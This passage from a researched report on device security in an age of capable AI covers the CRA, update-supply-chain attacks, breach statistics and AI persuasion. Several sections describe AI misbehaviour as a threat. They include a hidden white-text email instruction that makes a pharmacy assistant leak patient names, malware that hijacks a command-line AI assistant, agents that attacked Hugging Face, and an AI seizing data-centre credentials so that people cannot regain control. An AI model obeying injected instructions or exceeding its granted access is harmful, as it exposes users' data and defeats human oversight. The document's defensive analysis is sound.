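The Act requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" but no particular technique, such as memory-safe languages or proofs, so a router whose software is written in C can comply. Much will depend on the technical standards that define that level. A router maker can assess its own product only if it follows recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor. According to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, the standards needed for self-assessment were still unavailable in October 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first one on 18 November,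 barely a year before the main duties begin.

The British rules require less. Makers must announce how long they will provide updates, but the rules set no minimum and exclude most laptops. Still, their ban on shared default passwords is easy to enforce and removes a common way into home devices.

Liability would address strangers' losses more directly than a label would. In 2023 the White House proposed making software companies liable for careless security, but Congress does not appear to have acted on it. The EU's liability directive treats software as a product, and a maker's failure to supply security updates can count as a defect. However, only private individuals can claim under the directive, and not for property they use solely for work, so French supermarkets could not use it to recover the cost of food lost in the freezer attacks.

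### The dangers of new code and automatic updates

New devices contain new code, which brings new flaws. Porting Bun to Rust introduced at least 19 faults, even though the program has an unusually large set of tests. Makers can reduce this risk by using AI to search for flaws before they sell a device, when repairs are cheapest.

Widespread replacement could also make correlated failures worse, since one mistake in the specification of a popular verified kernel could expose every device that used it. Two or three independent designs would limit the damage, but somebody would have to pay for a separate proof of each.

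Automatic updates create a larger risk. A device normally installs any update that carries the maker's digital signature, so whoever controls the signing key, or the computers that build the software, can put a program on every device at once. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders added a hidden program to the company's network-management software while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Some customers escaped because they had neglected their updates. The hidden program waited up to two weeks before doing anything.

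In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar problem by accident. Its program expected 21 pieces of information from one part of its own code and received 20. The program read past the end of the list, and because it ran inside the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

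If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. A gradual release would not have caught the SolarWinds program, which did nothing visible for days. Gradual releases also delay urgent patches, which is dangerous when attackers can build an exploit within a day, as with PHP2Shell. A maker could release emergency patches to everyone at once, but an attacker who controlled its signing key would label the malicious update an emergency.

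Other defences are more useful against a deliberate attack. A maker can require several people to approve each update, with their keys on different kinds of device. It can also let an outside organisation build the program from the same source code and check that the result matches the maker's. This check would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders' code was not in the company's stored source files.

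The EU Act deals with this risk partly by requiring makers to report severe incidents. Mondaq gives the example of an attacker compromising a maker's update channel. The maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, but that can be months after the attack begins. SolarWinds began sending out the altered software in March 2020 and didn't learn of it until December.

Automatic updates are probably still worth the risk for phones and home routers, since many owners would otherwise never install a patch. Power stations can reasonably test each update on a spare controller first, provided they protect the other controllers in the meantime.

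Reporting systems are another attractive target, because an intruder who copied their records would avoid much of the work of finding flaws. The European platform collects details of flaws that attackers are already using, sometimes before a fix exists. It opened on the day the reporting duties began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, in July, it had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In October, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, MeriTalk reports.

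### Whether a crisis strengthens the wrong methods

Peterson and colleagues predicted that panic after a major breach would lead people to put even more effort into entrenched techniques that "do not and cannot work".

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of government systems and expand the use of AI in defensive tools. Agencies also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, and look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities. The order created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It did not mention memory-safe languages, formal verification or least authority. Its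 stated purpose includes modernising systems, which could include replacing them, but its deadlines of 30 and 60 days are too short for that.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, and the programme coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The software that CISA and the Treasury later launched checks reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This is useful because reports overwhelmed maintainers in 2026, but it does not change how anyone builds software.

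Jay Gazlay of CISA is a clear example. In MeriTalk's account of his October talk, he remarked on the flaws in unverified software and recommended asset inventories, lists of software components, stronger identity controls and divided networks, but did not ask anyone to buy or build verified software. One reason may be that agencies can hardly buy any. He also pointed out that attackers were still getting into critical infrastructure every day with familiar methods.

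The 2017 paper has so far predicted the direction of the American response well, but its claim that the familiar methods cannot work is too strong. Dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others applies the principle of least authority to whole machines, and it is one of the few measures that protect devices that no longer have a maker. Patching protects owners who do it quickly. Both measures can take effect within months, which no replacement programme can do.

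Some efforts go beyond these methods. DARPA is paying for research on translating C into Rust, and the Linux Foundation is working with companies to use AI to secure critical open-source software, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The EU Act will require makers to consider security when designing products. But DARPA's programme and the Act both date from 2024, before the alarm over Mythos Preview, which fits the view that fundamental changes have to begin before the emergency.

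Spending would be a better test than official statements. The June order told officials to look for grants that could fund detecting flaws, but did not tell them to do the same for the rewriting that IFP wants the government to pay for.

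## What attackers could still do if devices were secure

Suppose the world replaces all its insecure devices. Every router, server and pump now meets a sensible security specification, every chip works as designed, and no exploit works on any of them. Real specifications have gaps, but assume these have none. Someone who sends the home router a 200-byte user name now gets an error message, but someone who types in the owner's password still gets the settings page, because the router is meant to show it to anyone with the password.

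Most of the attacks that remained would be like this one. The device would do exactly what it should, but for the wrong person.

### How intrusions begin now

Two annual reports give a rough idea of how many attacks would remain. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to autumn 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations the firm carried out in 2025.

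| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant | Would secure devices stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% | Yes |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% | No |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% | Mostly not |
| An invented story (Mandiant: voice phishing) | 6% | 11% | No |
| An insider | Left out | 6% | No |
| Another intruder's earlier break-in | Not given | 10% | Depends on the earlier break-in |
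| A malicious or hijacked website | Not given | 8% | Sometimes |
| A supplier's compromised systems | Not given | 5% | Depends on how the supplier was compromised |

The two firms sort their cases differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Both found that attackers got in through exploited flaws much more often than by any other route. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common route. Both datasets end before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the share of intrusions that secure devices would prevent has probably grown since.

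Secure devices would have stopped the 32% of intrusions in Mandiant's figures that began with an exploit. Another 32% began with phone calls, stolen credentials, phishing emails or insiders, and nearly all of those could have begun the same way even if the devices had been secure. The rest are hard to assign to either group.

Some of the attackers who lost their exploits would switch to stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls, so intrusions would fall by less than these figures suggest. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password could no longer use a flaw to get further, but he might not need one. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that intruders abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with credential abuse.

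Secure devices would help least in the cloud, where companies run much of their AI. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated. Another 68% came through routes that don't require a flaw in a device: voice phishing (23%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) and insiders (14%).

### People who can let an intruder in

Many companies have a help desk that resets passwords for employees who are locked out. Mandiant describes a criminal group that calls these desks, pretends to be an employee, and asks for a new password and a change to the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. If the help desk agrees, the criminal can log in even though the login system is working correctly.

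Another group phoned employees in the first half of 2025 and talked them into approving an application that looked like one their company already used. The attackers controlled the application, and the approval gave it valid permission to read the company's data. Other criminals bribed employees or contractors for their logins. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that these workers went undiscovered for a median of 122 days.

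An AI system could make the same calls. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to talk its way past people, but Peterson and her co-authors doubted it. The best evidence on persuasion now comes from AISI and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

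In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI.

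Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost immediately, so its advantage seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster.

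That matters for voice phishing, because an AI on the phone has to speak at about human speed. The study did not test speech, but its results suggest that an AI caller would be about as persuasive as a very good human, rather than far better. It would still be useful to an attacker, who could make thousands of calls at once.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also much easier than getting a trained employee to break a rule. The final experiment comes somewhat closer, because people gave up real money. The AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But few people have a reason to distrust that charity, while help desk staff can learn to distrust callers. The results give Tegmark and Omohundro some support, but they don't show that an AI system could talk its way past a suspicious guard.

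A company can also leave fewer decisions to its staff. For example, it could require an employee who has lost a phone to come in person, or require two managers to approve each new administrator. An attacker would then have to deceive more people, though the rules would somewhat inconvenience everyone else.

### Bad settings

A device that meets its specification still applies careless settings. If an administrator gives every employee access to the payroll folder, every employee can open it, even on a system proven to enforce permissions correctly. Mandiant saw attackers use badly configured login systems to issue themselves certificates and create administrator accounts that bypassed the second login check.

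Owners are slow to correct such mistakes. Among the suppliers whose cloud accounts Verizon examined, only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly set up second login checks. Resolving half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions found took almost eight months. By comparison, organisations took a median of 43 days to completely patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting.

Safer defaults would prevent some of these mistakes, and software could warn an owner about an unusual permission, but only the owner knows who should see the payroll.

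### AI agents that already have access

Suppose the pharmacist's AI assistant can read her mail, look up patients and send messages. A stranger emails her a question about opening hours. The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to send the names of all patients on a certain drug to another address. The assistant reads the whole email and follows the instruction. This is another case of the confused deputy, but with instructions written in plain English. The mail program, the patient database and the network all worked correctly, and the assistant used only access that the pharmacist gave it.

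Criminals have already used victims' own AI tools against them. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checks whether a computer's owner has installed a command-line AI assistant. If so, it gives the assistant prepared instructions to search for configuration files, which may contain access keys. In the thought experiment, QUIETVAULT could no longer get in through a flaw, but an employee could still install it by mistake.

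An agent may also misuse its access without outside help, as the incidents of 2026 suggest. An agent that a company has made an administrator would not need to break in, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among AI security priorities. These frameworks would control what each agent may do and let people check afterwards what it did.

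Least authority would help here too. If the part of the assistant that reads strangers' mail cannot open the patient database or send anything, the white text has no effect. But people want an assistant because it can read a message and act on it. An assistant that asked permission for every action would save little time, and its owner would soon approve requests without reading them.

### Why a neural network resists proof

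Engineers proved that seL4 keeps programs apart, but nobody can currently prove that the pharmacist's assistant obeys only her, partly because nobody can write the specification for such a proof. If she forwards a stranger's email with the note "please deal with this", she has adopted some of the stranger's requests as her own. Sensible people could disagree about which ones, but a proof requires an exact rule that covers every possible email.

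Proving that a neural network handles instructions from strangers correctly would be a further problem. The seL4 kernel has a few thousand lines of code, and engineers can state the purpose of each operation. They can therefore prove that each one preserves a property such as "no program can reach another's memory". The program that runs a neural network is also fairly short. It mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, and someone could prove that it does this arithmetic correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on billions of weights that came out of training, and nobody chose any of them for a stated purpose. No single operation in the network recognises instructions from strangers, so engineers can't check that behaviour one operation at a time.

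They also cannot check every case, because a model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens could receive 10^5,000 different messages of 1,000 tokens. The sorting function also had too many possible inputs to list, but its loop invariant covered them all. Nobody has found anything comparable for how a large language model responds to text.

For very small networks, a prover can divide the problem into cases. In one simple type of network, each unit is either on or off, so 10 units give at most 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 units give at most about 10^301. A good prover can dismiss many combinations at once, but modern models have far more than 1,000 units.

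Testing can show that an assistant usually ignores hostile messages. But if it ignores 99.9% of them, an attacker who sends 10,000 can expect it to obey about ten.

A more promising approach is to prove properties of the software around the network. Formal verification ranked ninth in importance among the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted, and they describe its aim as preventing specific actions, such as sending data out without authorisation. The pharmacy could pass all the assistant's messages through a small verified program that delivers them only to addresses on a list. No message would then go to the stranger, whatever the network produced, but the assistant could still send the wrong dose to a hospital on the list.

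### Harmful owners and physical attack

Secure devices would still follow their owners' commands, even when the owners meant to cause harm. A government that wanted to cut off a rebellious region's electricity could order the grid company to do it, and the company's engineers would use their own logins.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) asked 272 experts to estimate the chances of catastrophe from 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts put the chance above 10% for five of the risks, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. One of the five was the centralisation of power, which requires no flaw in any device. These estimates are opinions, and the survey set a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, such as a loss of $100 billion. But they suggest that much of what worries experts about AI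 would remain even if every device were secure.

Physical attacks would also remain possible. A saboteur can smash a controller, cut its cable or heat a freezer's temperature sensor to give the controller a false reading. But a saboteur has to visit each target in person, so secure devices would make it much harder to strike everywhere at once.

### Whether hardening has to be nearly perfect

This section has so far assumed that every device is secure, but a real programme to secure them would miss many. People who write about AI risk disagree about how much good such a programme would do. Some argue that hardening has to be nearly perfect, because a capable attacker will turn to whatever the defenders left out. Others reply that even partial hardening makes an attack slower and more expensive, and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

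Suppose an organisation has 100 systems, and an attacker needs to get into only one. If each has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting in. Reducing each system's chance to 0.1% would lower this to just under 10%, as would making 90 of the systems perfect and leaving the other ten at 1%.

But the ten left out are likely to be the oldest, such as the scanner that nobody can update. If an attacker with excellent tools has a 40% chance against each of them, it will get into at least one 99.4% of the time. Perfecting the other 90 systems therefore does almost nothing to keep the attacker out of the organisation, although it makes the attacker's next step harder. This calculation supports the demand for near-perfection.

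By contrast, imperfect barriers can protect well when an attacker has to get through several in a row. Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights behind a firewall, an operating system's permission checks and the only chip that can decrypt them. If each barrier fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time.

This calculation is weakest where it assumes that the barriers fail independently. An attacker that studies all three will look for what they have in common, such as a kernel, an administrator's password or a library. If half of each barrier's 10% comes from one shared weakness, the attacker gets through about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as if the barriers were independent. It can also buy its own copies and practise on them, attacking the real barriers only once it knows how to pass all three. Defenders can choose barriers that have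 less in common, but these will cost more, and defenders may not know what the products share.

Detection strengthens the case for partial hardening. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out permanently. The attacker would get in before being shut out only about 9% of the time. If it could keep trying unnoticed, it would eventually get in.

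Delaying attackers helps much less if nobody is watching. A company that checks its alerts every morning would usually gain nothing from a barrier that holds for an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest range, so barriers that made it four times slower would add nearly two days. But Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone discovered them. When one criminal group breaks in on behalf of another, the second group also gets access much sooner than it used to. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

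Whether security must be near-perfect to help therefore depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a first foothold in a large organisation needs only one neglected machine, so the demand for near-perfection is largely justified in that case. Someone building a botnet needs many machines, so hardening 90% of the world's routers would leave only a tenth as many to hijack, and might even prevent an attack from spreading. Someone stealing a particular model's weights has to get past the barriers protecting them. Partial hardening is most useful there, provided the barriers differ from one another and someone responds to the alarms.

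### Who gains from unbreakable devices

A device that nobody can break into protects whoever controls it. The maker often partly controls it, because the device installs any update the maker signs. An owner who disagreed with the maker could not use a flaw to install different software. Dalrymple's proposed AI chips would restrict their owners on purpose. Even if several parties had to approve each new rule, a few people would have power over every such chip.

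Secure devices would make governments' own networks safer, but governments would lose the exploits that, according to *Gaming the Future*, the strongest states use mostly for spying. The prospect of losing them gives governments a reason to spend less on secure devices than the public interest would justify, or to ask device makers for a secret way in, which would be as valuable to a thief as the maker's signing key.

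Losing the intelligence that espionage provides might sometimes make the world more dangerous. Dubber and Lazar doubt that inspectors could enforce a ban on military AI agents. If they are right, espionage may be one of the few ways to learn that another country has built them.

Secure devices would also protect an AI system that already controlled them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could stop them. If an AI system obtained the only valid administrator credentials for a secure data centre, the data centre's engineers could not break back in and would have to cut the power. With chips like those Dalrymple proposes, opening the casing to recover control would destroy the keys. Before the devices became unbreakable, the people running such a data centre would therefore need a way to stop it that no AI system could take from them.
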